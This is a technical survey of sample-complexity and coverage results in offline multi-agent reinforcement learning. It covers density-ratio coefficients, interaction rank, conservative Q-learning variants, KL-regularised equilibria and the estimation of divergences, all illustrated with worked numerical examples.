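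With uniform play and equal counts, the older penalty is √(M/n), where M is now the number of joint actions, and the newer one is √(L/n). For ten players with five actions each and one record of each joint action, these are 1 and about 0.002. If a policy always plays the same joint action, each sum has a single term, so there are no errors to average out. The older penalty is then smaller by a factor of √L, so the newer one helps only when players randomise.

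For games with many players, Cui and Du choose the candidate policy with the smallest estimated gap. They compute it from optimistic and pessimistic values, as in the later method of Zhang and colleagues, but add up the differences over the players. In the worst case, the algorithm has to go through every candidate policy. For a one-round game, the Nash gap is at most of order

m·√(C·Σ_j A_j / n),

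up to logarithms, where C is the unilateral coefficient of the equilibrium. The factor m appears in the theorem, whose gap sums over m players, but the corollary that states the headline result leaves it out. It matters for the numbers. With ten players, five actions, C = 5 and a target gap of 0.1, the formula gives 2.5 million records with this factor and 25,000 without it.

If the learner knows in advance that the equilibrium lies in a finite set of candidates, L is at most about the logarithm of the size of that set. With a million candidates, L is at most about 14, regardless of the number of players.

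A known lower bound shows that learning a Nash equilibrium of a general game takes a number of samples exponential in the number of players. Cui and Du argue that these results are consistent with the bound because the coverage assumption supplies additional information about the equilibrium. A dataset with a small C already concentrates on the right part of the game, which someone had to know or discover.

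The theorem also has a minimum dataset size, which can itself be exponential. It requires

n ≥ 8·log(S·H·Π_j A_j / δ) / p_min,

where S is the number of states, H the number of steps, δ the tolerated probability of failure and p_min the smallest non-zero probability of any state and joint action in the data. For the one-round example with uniform data and δ = 0.05, this is about 1.5 billion records, far more than the 2.5 million from the main formula. If the data are instead spread evenly over the 41 joint actions in the cross around a deterministic equilibrium, the minimum is only about 6,300.

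Another version of the theorem uses observed frequencies in place of the true probabilities and has no explicit minimum, but its coefficient is infinite if any relevant joint action is missing from the dataset. When the equilibrium is uniform play, every joint action is relevant, so the dataset needs at least 9,765,625 records for the bound to be finite.

This happens because the algorithm assigns unseen joint actions a reward of 0 in the pessimistic evaluation and 1 in the optimistic one. After a million uniform records, about 90 per cent of the joint actions are still unseen, so the two evaluations of uniform play differ by at least 0.9. Yet the plain average of 10,000 uniform records estimates the reward of uniform play with a standard error of at most 0.005. The exponential minimum is therefore at least partly a limitation of this algorithm, and an estimator that pools rewards across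 joint actions can avoid it for some policies.

When the learner fits a reward function by least squares, the complexity factor takes another form. In Chen and Zhang's bound for general-sum games, the coefficient multiplies log|Q|, where Q is the set of candidate reward functions. Suppose Q contains every table that assigns one of ten reward levels to each joint action. For ten players with five actions each, log|Q| is then about 22 million, however good the coverage is. If each player's reward is instead a sum of nine pairwise tables, one for each opponent, the tables have only 225 entries in total, and log|Q| is about 518.

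### Rewards in which few players interact

A restriction of this kind also reduces the effect of distribution shift. Zhan and colleagues define the interaction rank of a function f(x, y_1, …, y_W) as the smallest K for which f is a sum of terms that each depend on x and at most K − 1 of the y's. For player i's reward, x is the context together with player i's own action, and the y's are the actions of the W = N − 1 other players.

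A reward of rank 1 depends only on the player's own action. A reward of rank 2 can be a sum of pairwise interactions, as in polymatrix games, where each player in effect plays a separate two-player game against every opponent. If a reward depends only on a few neighbours in a network, its rank is at most one more than the number of neighbours. With N players, the rank is at most N.

The result assumes that the players acted independently in the data, given the context. Let C be the single-agent coverage coefficient, the largest density ratio for any one player's own actions, which is 5 in the running example. If all ten players change their policies, the joint density ratio can reach C^10. Without further structure, the squared error can grow by the same factor.

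For rank 2, a short argument explains why the growth is much smaller. Write the error of the estimated reward as

Z(x, y) = Z_0(x) + Σ_j Z_j(x, y_j),

and arrange the terms so that each Z_j averages to zero over y_j under the data. This is always possible, since any non-zero average can move into Z_0. Because the players acted independently, the products of different terms also average to zero, and

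E_data[Z²] = E_data[Z_0²] + Σ_j E_data[Z_j²].

A small total error under the data therefore means that every term is small. Each term involves the actions of at most two players, so a change of policy multiplies its average square by at most C². The square of a sum of N terms is at most N times the sum of their squares. Together,

E_new[Z²] ≤ N·C²·E_data[Z²].

For ten players the factor is 250 instead of 9,765,625.

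The independence assumption is essential. Suppose two opponents always chose the same action in the data. Errors of +0.3 in one opponent's term and −0.3 in the other's would cancel in every record, leaving the least-squares loss unchanged. The errors would no longer cancel once the opponents chose different actions.

For rank K, the general theorem of Zhan and colleagues bounds the growth by a constant times (2W)^(2(K−1))·C^K. The exponent of C is now the rank rather than the number of players, but the factor (2W)^(2(K−1)) is large. Extending the argument above to higher ranks gives a smaller bound, C^K times the number of terms in the sum.

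| Interaction rank, ten players, C = 5 | C^K | Theorem, without its constant | Number of terms × C^K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 25 | 8,100 | 250 |
| 3 | 125 | 13,122,000 | 5,750 |
| No restriction | 9,765,625 | – | – |

At rank 3, the theorem's bound is worse than the bound that assumes no structure, although the sharper count still gives a large saving. Both the theorem's bound and the sharper count require the true reward and the fitted function to have low rank. If three players interact in a way that pairwise terms can't express, a rank-2 model has an error that more data will not remove.

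Low rank also improves the coverage condition that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2023 for general function classes. Their coefficient is the worst-case ratio, over the class, of a reward function's squared error under a deviation to its squared error under the data. This ratio can be as large as the unilateral density ratio for a general class, but it is at most of order C^K for a class of rank K, apart from the factor that depends on the number of players.

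C^K describes how much the error grows, and the number of samples in the guarantee for the resulting algorithm is considerably larger. In that algorithm, each player repeatedly updates its own policy using the estimated rewards. It pays a penalty for leaving the data, measured by the χ² divergence, which is the average of (p/ν − 1)² when the new policy has probabilities p and the data have probabilities ν. The output is an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. If e is the average squared reward error under the data, no player can gain more than about

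C·((2N²)^(K−1)·e)^(1/(3K−1))

by deviating. For K = 2 the last exponent is 1/5. With ten players, C = 5 and a target of 0.1, e must be about 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹. Since e falls like 1/n, this takes about 60 billion records, even before counting the size of the function class. The unstructured scaling of C^N/ε² gives about 1 billion. At twenty players the comparison reverses, with about 250 billion records against 10^16.

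The large exponent comes from tuning the penalty. A weaker penalty distorts the players' incentives less, but it lets their policies move further from the data, where the estimated rewards are less accurate. In return, the algorithm is fast because each update involves only one player's actions, whereas Cui and Du's method searches over joint policies. It also needs only single-agent coverage, whose coefficient is never larger than the unilateral coefficient for independently collected data.

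### Changing one agent at a time in cooperative learning

In cooperative learning all agents share one reward, and the goal is the best joint policy. A common approach is conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of actions that the new policy chooses more often than the data do. If the agents that produced the data followed a policy μ(a | s) in state s, the size of the reduction depends on

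D(π, μ) = Σ_a π(a | s)·[π(a | s)/μ(a | s) − 1],

which is the average density ratio minus one. When the agents act independently under both policies, density ratios multiply, and the joint value is Π_i(1 + D_i) − 1, where D_i is the same quantity for agent i alone. The penalty can then become so large that the learner undervalues every policy that differs from the data.

Shao, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Conservative Q Learning for Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by changing one agent's action at a time. They draw that agent's action from the new policy, take everyone else's from the data, and average the resulting penalties over the agents with weights λ_i that sum to one. The product becomes the weighted average Σ_i λ_i·D_i, which does not grow just because there are more agents. They proved that the joint penalty exceeds this average by a factor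 of at least

exp(Σ_{i≠j} KL(π_i ‖ μ_i)),

where j is the agent whose policy is furthest from the data.

Their performance guarantee shows the same difference. Suppose each agent chose every action with probability at least p in the data. With m agents, a penalty of strength α and a discount factor γ, penalizing joint actions reduces reward by at most α/(1 − γ)·(1/p^m − 1). Penalizing one agent's actions at a time reduces it by at most α/(1 − γ)·(1/p − 1). For ten agents and p = 0.2, 1/p^m − 1 is 9,765,624 and 1/p − 1 is 4.

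Both guarantees subtract a sampling error, which the theorem treats as a constant that depends on the environment and the dataset. The result therefore removes exponential growth from the penalty but does not show that the values of rare joint actions are easy to estimate. The comparison also uses the same α for both methods. To guarantee the estimates stay below the true values, α must exceed a threshold inversely proportional to the divergence, so the milder penalty may need a larger α.

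Jin and Montana (2025) apply the same idea to the training targets in *Partial Action Replacement*. Q-learning estimates the value of an action by adding the immediate reward to the estimated value of the agents' next actions. In the paper's algorithm, SPaCQL, k randomly chosen agents take their next actions from their new policies, and the others repeat what they did in the data.

Their main lemma concerns total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities and lies between 0 and 1. If the agents acted independently in the data and those in a set S switch to new policies, then

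TV(d_S, d_μ) ≤ γ/(1 − γ)·Σ_{i∈S} TV(π_i, μ_i),

where d_S and d_μ are the discounted distributions of visited states after and before the switch, and the distances on the right are for the worst state. The proof switches the agents one by one. Each switch changes the joint action probabilities by at most that agent's own distance, and the factor γ/(1 − γ) adds up the effects on later states.

The bound is linear in the number of deviating agents, which Jin and Montana contrast with the exponential number of joint actions. Much of the contrast comes from the choice of measure. Suppose each agent chose uniformly among five actions in the data and now always plays the same one:

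| Measure of the shift in actions | One agent switches | All ten switch |
|---|---|---|
| Largest density ratio | 5 | 9,765,625 |
| Joint conservative penalty | 4 | 9,765,624 |
| Counterfactual penalty, equal weights | 0.4 | 4 |
| Total variation distance of joint actions | 0.8 | 0.9999999 |
| Sum of individual total variation distances | 0.8 | 8 |

Total variation never exceeds 1, so it can't grow exponentially, and the linear bound of 8 here is uninformative. With γ = 0.9, the lemma gives a bound below 1 only if the individual distances sum to less than 0.11, or 0.011 for each of ten agents. As with KL divergence, a small distance does not rule out a very large density ratio. The lemma also covers only the states, so in a one-round game, where γ is 0, the bound is 0 however much the actions change.

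Jin and Montana use the lemma to bound the error in the learned policy's estimated value. The bound has three terms: the policy's own suboptimality, the largest error of the estimated value function over all states and joint actions, and a shift term of 4γ/(1 − γ)²·Σ_i TV(π_i, μ_i). The shift term is unnecessary because the largest error already covers every joint action the learned policy could choose. The difficulty of coverage remains in that largest error, because a fixed dataset does not control the error on joint actions it lacks. An intermediate step of the proof uses the average error under the data. A bound based on that average would need the shift term and would be informative when all the agents stay close to the data.

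A second lemma drops the independence assumption and adds a term containing a constant κ, the total variation distance between the actual joint behaviour and independent play with the same individual frequencies. The number of agents does not appear explicitly in this term, but κ can depend on it. If all agents follow one shared coin flip, κ is 0.5 for two agents and 0.998 for ten.

Changing one agent at a time can also miss improvements that require several agents to change together. For example, if two robots must both grip a box to lift it and neither does in the data, replacing only one robot's action shows no benefit. SPaCQL therefore mixes targets with different numbers k of new actions. It trains several value estimates and weights each k by the inverse of their disagreement. For three agents with disagreements of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 for k = 1, 2 and 3, the weights are 0.57, 0.29 and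 0.14, and the average number of replaced actions is about 1.6. The shift term in the algorithm's error bound is proportional to this average rather than to the total of 3 agents. All three agents still switch to their learned policies at deployment, so the weighting makes the training targets more reliable but does not reduce the shift at deployment.

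## How far can a KL-regularised joint policy move from its reference policy?

KL regularisation can limit distribution shift even when all the players change their policies at once. The limit has to come from the exact form of the policy that maximises the regularised payoff, because a small KL divergence does not by itself bound the density ratio.

### The form of a regularised best response

Fix a context and the opponents' policies. Let q(a) be the player's estimated reward for action a, averaged over the opponents' actions. A regularised best response is the policy π that maximises

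Σ_a π(a)·q(a) − (1/η)·KL(π ‖ π^ref).

The solution multiplies each reference probability by e^(ηq(a)) and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

π†(a) = π^ref(a)·e^(ηq(a)) / Z, where Z = Σ_b π^ref(b)·e^(ηq(b)).

To check this, take logarithms, which gives q(a) = (1/η)·[log(π†(a)/π^ref(a)) + log Z]. Substituting this for q(a) turns the player's objective into

(1/η)·log Z − (1/η)·KL(π ‖ π†).

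Only the second term depends on π, and it is zero only when π = π†. So π† is the unique best response, and any other policy π falls short of it by exactly KL(π ‖ π†)/η. *Beyond Pessimism* uses the same identity to convert payoff losses into distances between policies.

The density ratio of the best response to the reference is e^(ηq(a))/Z, where Z is the average of e^(ηq(a)) under the reference. If every estimated reward lies between 0 and 1, the numerator and Z both lie between 1 and e^η, so the ratio lies between e^(−η) and e^η.

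Suppose the reference plays A 90 per cent of the time and B 10 per cent, and the estimated rewards are 0 for A and 1 for B. With η = 1, Z is 0.9 + 0.1 × 2.718 = 1.17, and the best response plays B 23 per cent of the time. The ratio for B is 2.32, below the limit of 2.72.

The bound holds for any reward estimates between 0 and 1, accurate or not, and the learner can keep them in that range by considering only reward functions with values between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the highest and lowest estimates matters, because adding a constant to every estimate multiplies the numerator and Z by the same factor. If the estimates ranged from 0 to 3, the bound would be e^(3η). *Beyond Pessimism* lets payoffs range from −1 to 1, so its bound is e^(2η), and η = 1 in that paper corresponds to η = 2 here.

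The bound also has a drawback. A regularised best response plays exactly the same set of actions as the reference, though with different probabilities, so it can't add a new action, however good, or completely drop an existing one.

### From one player to all the opponents

In a regularised Nash equilibrium of the estimated game, every player's policy is a regularised best response to the others. The bound of e^η therefore applies to each player, even though nobody can write down the equilibrium in advance. The players randomise independently, both in the learned policy π̂ and in the reference, so the ratio for the opponents' joint action is the product of their individual ratios:

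π̂_−i(a_−i | x) / π^ref_−i(a_−i | x) = ∏_{j≠i} π̂_j(a_j | x) / π^ref_j(a_j | x) ≤ e^(η(m−1)).

Chen and Zhang call this bound the shift constant, C_shift. It has m − 1 in the exponent rather than m because we evaluate player i's deviations. Player i may switch to any policy, and the data must cover every such switch anyway. In games with several steps, the ratios also multiply over time, as in *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026).

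In their paper on general-sum games, Chen and Zhang round the constant e^(η(m−1)) up to e^(ηm) to use one symbol throughout. This increases the bound by a factor of e^η, which is 2.7 for η = 1 and 148 for η = 5. The smaller constant also suffices for coarse correlated equilibria, although their proof moves all m players to the reference policy and so seems to require the larger one. Their coverage condition lets player i follow any policy while the others follow the reference, so only the m − 1 opponents need to be moved.

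C_shift compares the learned opponents with the reference policy, so comparing them with the data requires a second factor that measures how well the data cover deviations from the reference. In the earlier example of ten players with five actions each, uniformly random data and a uniform reference, the coverage coefficient for deviations from the reference is 5. With η = 1, the coefficient for deviations from the learned policy is at most 5·e^9, or about 40,500. Without regularisation it could reach 9,765,625.

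### Why mirror descent obeys the same bound

Computing an exact equilibrium can be infeasible, so practical algorithms approach one through repeated small updates. In Chen and Zhang's algorithm for fast rates, each player starts at the reference policy and updates it by mirror descent:

π^(t+1)(a) ∝ π^ref(a)^β · π^(t)(a)^(1−β) · e^(ηβq^(t)(a)).

The symbol ∝ means the right side must be rescaled to sum to one. β, between 0 and 1, sets the step size, and q^(t) contains the estimated rewards against the opponents' current policies.

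Every policy in this sequence has the form π^(t)(a) ∝ π^ref(a)·e^(ηg^(t)(a)) for some function g^(t) with values between 0 and 1. This is true at the start, with g^(1) = 0. If it is true at step t, we can substitute the form into the update. The powers of π^ref are β and 1 − β, which add up to one, and the exponents combine to give

g^(t+1)(a) = (1 − β)·g^(t)(a) + β·q^(t)(a).

This is a weighted average of two numbers between 0 and 1, so it also lies between 0 and 1. By induction, every policy in the sequence has this form. The argument for best responses then applies with g^(t) in place of q, which gives e^η for each player and C_shift for the opponents.

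Without the factor π^ref(a)^β, an update that multiplies the current policy by e^(αq^(t)(a)) can add α to the exponent every time. With α = 0.1, a single player's ratio could reach e^10, or about 22,000, after 100 updates.

Unrolling the recursion also gives g^(t) ≤ 1 − (1 − β)^(t−1), so policies early in the sequence stay closer to the reference. With β = 0.1, g is at most 0.41 after five updates. For nine opponents and η = 1, the joint ratio is then at most about 40, compared with 8,103 under the general bound. This tighter bound rarely matters here, because the algorithm returns a policy chosen at random from a long run, and the two bounds are nearly the same for most of that run.

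The algorithm in the general-sum paper uses β = 1/t, which makes g a plain average of all the estimated rewards so far. It returns a mixture of the joint policies from all its steps. At each step, multiplying the individual ratios shows that the joint policy is at most C_shift times the reference. We can't multiply ratios for the mixture directly because it is correlated, but an average of distributions that each satisfy this bound also satisfies it.

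*Beyond Pessimism* proves the corresponding result for a version whose step size α must not exceed η. With α = 2η, the first update alone would double the exponent and allow a ratio of e^(2η) in the scaling used here.

These proofs depend on the exponential form, which a nearly optimal policy may not have. If all actions have the same estimated reward, the best response is the reference policy. The policy in the earlier example has a density ratio of 100 and a KL divergence of 0.036, so in this case its regularised payoff is only 0.036 below the optimum when η = 1. A developer who trains a neural network with a KL penalty therefore can't conclude from a good training score that the e^η bound holds.

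### When is e^η close to the true ratio?

For an action with reference probability p, the ratio is largest when that action has an estimated reward of 1 and all the others have 0. It is then

e^η / (p·e^η + 1 − p).

This is always below e^η. It is also below 1/p, because no policy can play an action with probability greater than one.

With two equally likely reference actions and η = 1, the player chooses the better action 73 per cent of the time, so the ratio is 1.46. For nine such opponents, the ratios multiply to about 30.5, while the bound is e^9, or about 8,103. The table gives the largest possible ratios for other reference probabilities.

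| Reference probability of the favoured action | One opponent, η = 1 | Nine opponents, η = 1 | Nine opponents, η = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.46 | 30.5 | 482 |
| 0.2 | 2.02 | 568 | 1.5 million |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 6,951 | 1.0 × 10^16 |
| 0.001 | 2.71 | 7,979 | 1.0 × 10^19 |
| General bound | 2.72 | 8,103 | 3.5 × 10^19 |

As the favoured action becomes rarer under the reference policy, the ratio approaches e^η. The ratios for all nine opponents can approach this limit together in a game where each player gets 1 for one rare action of their own and 0 for anything else. Therefore, no smaller constant can hold for every game and reference policy.

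The bound can be very loose for a particular reference policy. In the example with five equally likely actions, no opponent's ratio can exceed 5. When η is above log 5 (about 1.61), e^η is greater than 5, so C_shift adds no information beyond that limit.

A learned policy also can't move as far from a reference policy that already performs well. If the reference policy's average estimated reward is q̄, then Z is at least e^(ηq̄), because the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so the ratio is at most e^(η(1−q̄)). If all nine opponents' reference policies have an average estimated reward of 0.7 against the others' learned policies, the joint bound for η = 1 falls from 8,103 to e^2.7, or about 15.

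After training, the learner knows both the reference policy and the learned policy, so instead of using a general formula it can calculate each opponent's largest ratio in each context and multiply these ratios. The change-of-measure argument also holds with this product, which is never larger than C_shift when the learned policies have the exponential form.

### The average shift is much smaller

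The KL divergence of a regularised best response from its reference is at most η²/8. To prove this, let s run from 0 to 1 and define the policies π_s(a) ∝ π^ref(a)·e^(sηq(a)), which lead from the reference to the best response. Let K(s) be the logarithm of the constant that rescales π_s:

K(s) = log Σ_a π^ref(a)·e^(sηq(a)).

Its first derivative K′(s) is η times the average of q under π_s, and its second derivative K″(s) is η² times the variance of q under π_s. The definition of KL divergence and integration by parts give

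KL(π† ‖ π^ref) = K′(1) − K(1) = ∫₀¹ s·K″(s) ds.

A quantity between 0 and 1 has variance at most 1/4, so K″(s) is at most η²/4. Since the integral of s from 0 to 1 is 1/2, the resulting bound is η²/8. The same proof works for mirror descent with g^(t) in place of q.

A lemma in *Beyond Pessimism* also leads to the bound η²/8. It bounds the KL divergence between two policies of exponential form by half the square of the largest difference between their exponents. Comparing ηq with 0 gives η²/2, but subtracting 1/2 from every reward leaves the policy unchanged and reduces the largest difference to η/2, which tightens the bound to η²/8.

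For independent players, the logarithm of the joint ratio is the sum of the individual logarithms, so KL divergences add where density ratios multiply. The total for the opponents is at most (m − 1)·η²/8. Pinsker's inequality states that total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. So

TV(π̂_−i, π^ref_−i) ≤ √((m − 1)·η²/16) = η·√(m − 1)/4.

The KL bound also limits how much the probability of any event can change. For nine opponents and η = 1, the KL bound is 1.125 and the total variation bound is 0.75. If each opponent has two equally likely reference actions, the actual KL and total variation can reach about 1.0 and 0.54.

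The gap between the density ratio and the KL divergence grows with the number of players. With 100 opponents and η = 0.1, C_shift is about 22,000, but the KL divergence is at most 0.125 and no event's probability can change by more than 25 percentage points.

Both results are possible because only rare outcomes can have very large ratios. In the table's row for p = 0.01, the joint action with a ratio of 6,951 at η = 1 has a probability of 10^−18 under the reference policy and about 7 × 10^−15 under the learned policy. Even a completely wrong reward estimate for this joint action would have almost no effect on the average error.

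### Why the proofs use the largest ratio

The proofs have to bound the squared reward error under the learned opponents, E_π̂[Z²], using the squared error under the reference opponents, E_ref[Z²]. The action of player i stays fixed in this comparison. The largest density ratio gives

E_π̂[Z²] ≤ C_shift·E_ref[Z²].

If more data reduce the error under the reference by a factor of ten, this bound also falls by a factor of ten. Since Z² lies between 0 and 1, total variation gives instead

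E_π̂[Z²] ≤ E_ref[Z²] + η·√(m − 1)/4.

The added term does not depend on the amount of data. For nine opponents and η = 1, it leaves a possible error of 0.75 even when the estimates are perfect under the reference policy. This bound therefore can't show that the learner converges to an equilibrium.

There is a compromise, which uses the average of the squared density ratio. Let w be the density ratio of the learned opponents to the reference. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

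E_π̂[Z²] = E_ref[w·Z²] ≤ √E_ref[w²]·√E_ref[Z⁴] ≤ √E_ref[w²]·√E_ref[Z²].

The last step holds because Z⁴ is at most Z² when Z² is at most 1. For a single opponent, w is a number between 1 and e^η, divided by that number's average under the reference. The average of w² is then at most (e^η + 1)²/(4e^η), by a standard inequality for quantities between two positive limits. For η = 1 this bound is 1.27. For nine opponents the bound is 1.27^9, and its square root is only about 2.95.

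The table compares the three bounds for nine opponents and η = 1.

| Squared error under the reference | Largest ratio | Total variation | Average squared ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−2 | 81 | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| 10^−4 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.029 |
| 10^−6 | 0.0081 | 0.75 | 0.0029 |
| 10^−8 | 0.000081 | 0.75 | 0.00029 |

The average squared ratio gives a much smaller constant, but that constant multiplies the square root of the squared error. Least squares reduces the squared error at a rate of 1/n, so this bound falls only at 1/√n. Chen and Zhang want a rate of 1/n, so they need an inequality in which the constant multiplies the squared error itself.

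The fast rate is better only with a lot of data. In this example, the bound from the largest ratio becomes the smallest of the three once the squared error under the reference is below about 1.3 × 10^−7. Since that error falls roughly like 1/n, this takes at least several million records.

### Is the exponential factor necessary?

The same question arises with a single learner. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) study reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model on people's comparisons of its answers. The context is a prompt, an action is a whole answer, and the reference policy is typically the model before this stage of training. They prove that the density ratio of any optimal regularised policy to the reference lies between e^(−η) and e^η, and use this to show that a learner can act directly on its estimates,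 with no bonus or penalty for uncertainty.

A single answer usually has a tiny probability under a language model, so the limit of 1/p is of little use. But in the formula for the largest ratio, p can also be the total probability of several equally good answers. If the reference policy puts half its probability on answers with reward 1 and half on answers with reward 0, no answer's ratio exceeds 1.46 for η = 1, however rare each answer is.

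In Wu and colleagues' offline guarantees, the number of samples needed is inversely proportional to the target error, but the constants grow exponentially with η. One guarantee assumes that each answer has a hidden reward that determines people's preferences. Its factor is 6η·e^(2η+1), which rises from about 121 at η = 1 to about 1,800 at η = 2. The other allows any pattern of preferences, including circular ones, and treats learning as a game between two policies. Its factor is 8η·(e^(2η) + 4η²·e^(8η)), which rises from about 95,000 to 2.3 billion over the same range. Part of this comes from moving both players' policies to the reference policy.

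Wu and colleagues leave open whether these exponential factors are necessary. In their simulations with six actions, learners without a bonus for uncertainty accumulated only slightly more loss than learners with one. The simulations used η = 1 throughout, so they don't show how the loss grows with η.

In two-player zero-sum games, *Beyond Pessimism* replaces the exponential factor with η + η³. Its proof compares the learned policy with the true equilibrium, and the distance between them shrinks as the reward estimates improve. The learned policy's distance from the reference policy does not shrink in this way, because the equilibrium usually differs from the reference. The argument relies on one player's gain being the other's loss, so it doesn't carry over directly to general games.

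It also assumes that the data cover deviations from the regularised equilibrium, which the learner does not know. If we know only how well the data cover deviations from the reference policy, we have to convert that into coverage of deviations from the equilibrium. Because the equilibrium policies are also regularised best responses, the conversion can introduce a factor of up to C_shift, which brings back the exponential factor.

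## Can coverage be checked without knowing the equilibrium?

The equilibrium-anchored coefficient C* measures coverage around a policy the learner has not yet found. Chen and Zhang call this circular, because checking whether the data suffice to find the equilibrium would require already knowing it. They add that a general game can have several equilibria.

This objection applies to checking the condition, not to learning under it, because Cui and Du's algorithm runs without C*. The coefficient is well defined even when there are several equilibria, since it is a minimum over them. *Beyond Pessimism* points out that the KL-regularised equilibrium is unique in two-player zero-sum games, so regularisation removes some of the ambiguity.

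General-sum games can still have several regularised equilibria if the regularisation is weak. Suppose two drivers each choose left or right, both get 1 if they choose the same side and 0 otherwise, and the reference policy is a fair coin. A driver who expects the other to choose left with probability q then chooses left with probability 1/(1 + e^(−η(2q−1))). For η up to 2, the only equilibrium is for both drivers to follow the coin. For η = 3 there are two more, one in which each driver chooses left with probability 0.93 and one in which each chooses right with probability 0.93.

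### Coverage around the reference policy

Chen and Zhang replace the unknown equilibrium with the known reference policy. Their condition requires the data to cover every joint policy in which one player does anything at all and the others follow π^ref. The reference-anchored coefficient C_ref is the largest density ratio over these policies:

ρ(x)·π_i(a_i | x)·π^ref_−i(a_−i | x) / μ(x, a).

For any given joint action, this ratio is largest when the deviating player always plays a_i, so that π_i(a_i | x) = 1. Therefore

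C_ref = max over i, x, a of ρ(x)·π^ref_−i(a_−i | x) / μ(x, a).

If the reference policy produced the data, μ(x, a) is ρ(x) times the product of the players' reference probabilities. Everything cancels except the deviating player's own probability, so C_ref is one divided by the smallest probability that the reference gives to any single player's action. With five equally likely actions per player, C_ref is 5 for any number of players. If one player has an action with probability 0.001, C_ref is at least 1,000.

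The figure of 1,000 can overstate the difficulty. With η = 1, a regularised player can raise the probability of that action from 0.001 to at most 0.0027. Chen and Zhang's proof bounds the reward error at the worst single action, so it requires data that cover a player who always chooses that action. A proof that averaged the error over regularised policies could use e^η, or 2.72, in place of 1,000.

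If the reference never plays some action, the formula gives infinity, but we can leave that action out of the maximum because regularised players never choose it either. *Beyond Pessimism* excludes such actions from the start.

Chen and Zhang suggest using the policy that generated the data as the reference. This works only if the players acted independently, because the reference has to be a product policy. In the traffic-light records, the drivers never both go, so C_ref is infinite if the reference has each driver toss a separate coin. Even if the players acted independently, C_ref can grow exponentially with the number of players when the reference differs from the data policy, as C* can when the equilibrium differs from the data policy.

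### How far apart can the two coefficients be?

In a regularised equilibrium, the density ratio of the m − 1 opponents to the reference lies between 1/C_shift and C_shift, where C_shift = e^(η(m−1)). Multiplying by ρ(x)/μ(x, a) and taking the maximum gives

C_ref / C_shift ≤ C* ≤ C_shift·C_ref,

where C* now refers to equilibria of the regularised game. If one coefficient is finite, so is the other, but either can be the larger.

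Suppose ten players have five actions each, the reference is uniform and η = 1. Each player gets 1 for a favourite action and 0 for anything else. In equilibrium, a player chooses the favourite 40 per cent of the time and each other action 15 per cent of the time.

| Source of the data | C_ref | C* |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 5 | 2,840 |
| Equilibrium policy | 96 | 6.7 |
| Half from each | 9.5 | 13 |

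The new condition is therefore easier to state but not automatically weaker. A guarantee based on C_ref also has to include C_shift, because the learned opponents don't follow the reference. In the first row, the product is about 40,500, while the actual coefficient at the equilibrium is 2,840. Chen, Zhang and their co-authors still use equilibrium-anchored coverage in their work on zero-sum games, including *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization*, and this lets them avoid the exponential factor.

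After training, the learner can replace π^ref_−i with its own policy π̂_−i in the formula for C_ref, so the factor C_shift is no longer needed. Knowing the reference is therefore most useful before training, for example when deciding whether to collect more data.

### Estimating the coefficient from records

Both papers by Chen and Zhang state that C_ref "can be empirically estimated", but the formula for C_ref divides by the data distribution μ, which both papers describe as unknown.

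The claim is right if the data include the logged probabilities with which the players chose their actions. In this setting the contexts in the data come from ρ, so ρ(x) cancels from the ratio and only those probabilities matter. If there are very many possible contexts, one can check the ratio only in those that appear in the data, unless the policies have a known form.

Without such logs, the learner has to estimate μ by counting, and the maximum tends to occur at the joint actions with the fewest observations. Suppose two players each choose uniformly among five actions and the reference is also uniform, so the true C_ref is 5. In 250 records, each of the 25 joint actions appears ten times on average, but the rarest typically appears four or five times. The estimated coefficient is then between 10 and 12.5.

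A safe estimate would replace each observed frequency with a lower confidence limit. The table shows how much this increases the ratio for a single rare joint action at 95 per cent confidence.

| Times the joint action appears | Increase in the ratio |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.2 times |
| 10 | 1.8 times |
| 1 | 19.5 times |
| 0 | No finite bound |

The last row is the main difficulty in games with many players. With ten players and uniform data, C_ref is still 5, but seeing each of the 9,765,625 joint actions at least once takes about 160 million records on average. If the learner can assume that the players acted independently, it has to estimate only 50 individual probabilities, and with 20,000 records the estimated coefficient is typically about 6. But that assumption must be justified separately, and it is false for the traffic-light records.

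The logarithm of the largest density ratio is the Rényi divergence of order infinity. This family of divergences includes KL divergence at order 1, and higher orders give more weight to large ratios. *Estimation of KL Divergence* (2016) shows that even for KL divergence, a learner with samples from both distributions has infinite worst-case error at every sample size unless the density ratio has a known bound. This happens because the distribution in the denominator can contain outcomes so rare that estimating their probabilities takes arbitrarily many samples.

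Skorski (2017), in *On the Complexity of Estimating Renyi Divergences*, likewise finds that for orders above 1 the number of samples needed depends heavily on rare outcomes in the denominator and has no general limit. This result doesn't apply directly to C_ref, because Skorski's learner knows the denominator and samples from the numerator, whereas for C_ref the known policy is in the numerator.

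Replacing the maximum with an average, such as the χ² divergence, still leaves a quantity that can be hard to estimate. According to *Minimax Rate-Optimal Estimation of Divergences between Discrete Distributions* (2016), when the density ratio can be as large as u, estimating this divergence reliably takes more than the order of u³ samples from the distribution in the denominator. Raising the limit on the ratio from 10 to 100 multiplies this requirement by a thousand.

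### Measuring extrapolation instead of density

Unlike a density ratio, the D²-divergence takes similarities between joint actions into account. It measures how far a learner can extrapolate from the data within its class Q of candidate reward functions. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, use it for a single learner, and *Beyond Pessimism* uses it for games. At context x and joint action a, it is

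D²(x, a) = max over g, h in Q of [g(x, a) − h(x, a)]² / E_μ[(g − h)²].

The numerator is the squared disagreement between two candidates at one joint action, and the denominator is their average squared disagreement on the data. If D² is small, two candidates that agree on the data must nearly agree at (x, a) too. The estimated and true reward functions both belong to Q, so the regression error satisfies Z(x, a)² ≤ D²(x, a)·E_μ[Z²]. Averaging over a policy π gives

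E_π[Z²] ≤ E_π[D²]·E_μ[Z²].

The average of D² under π thus takes the place of the largest density ratio in the change-of-measure inequality.

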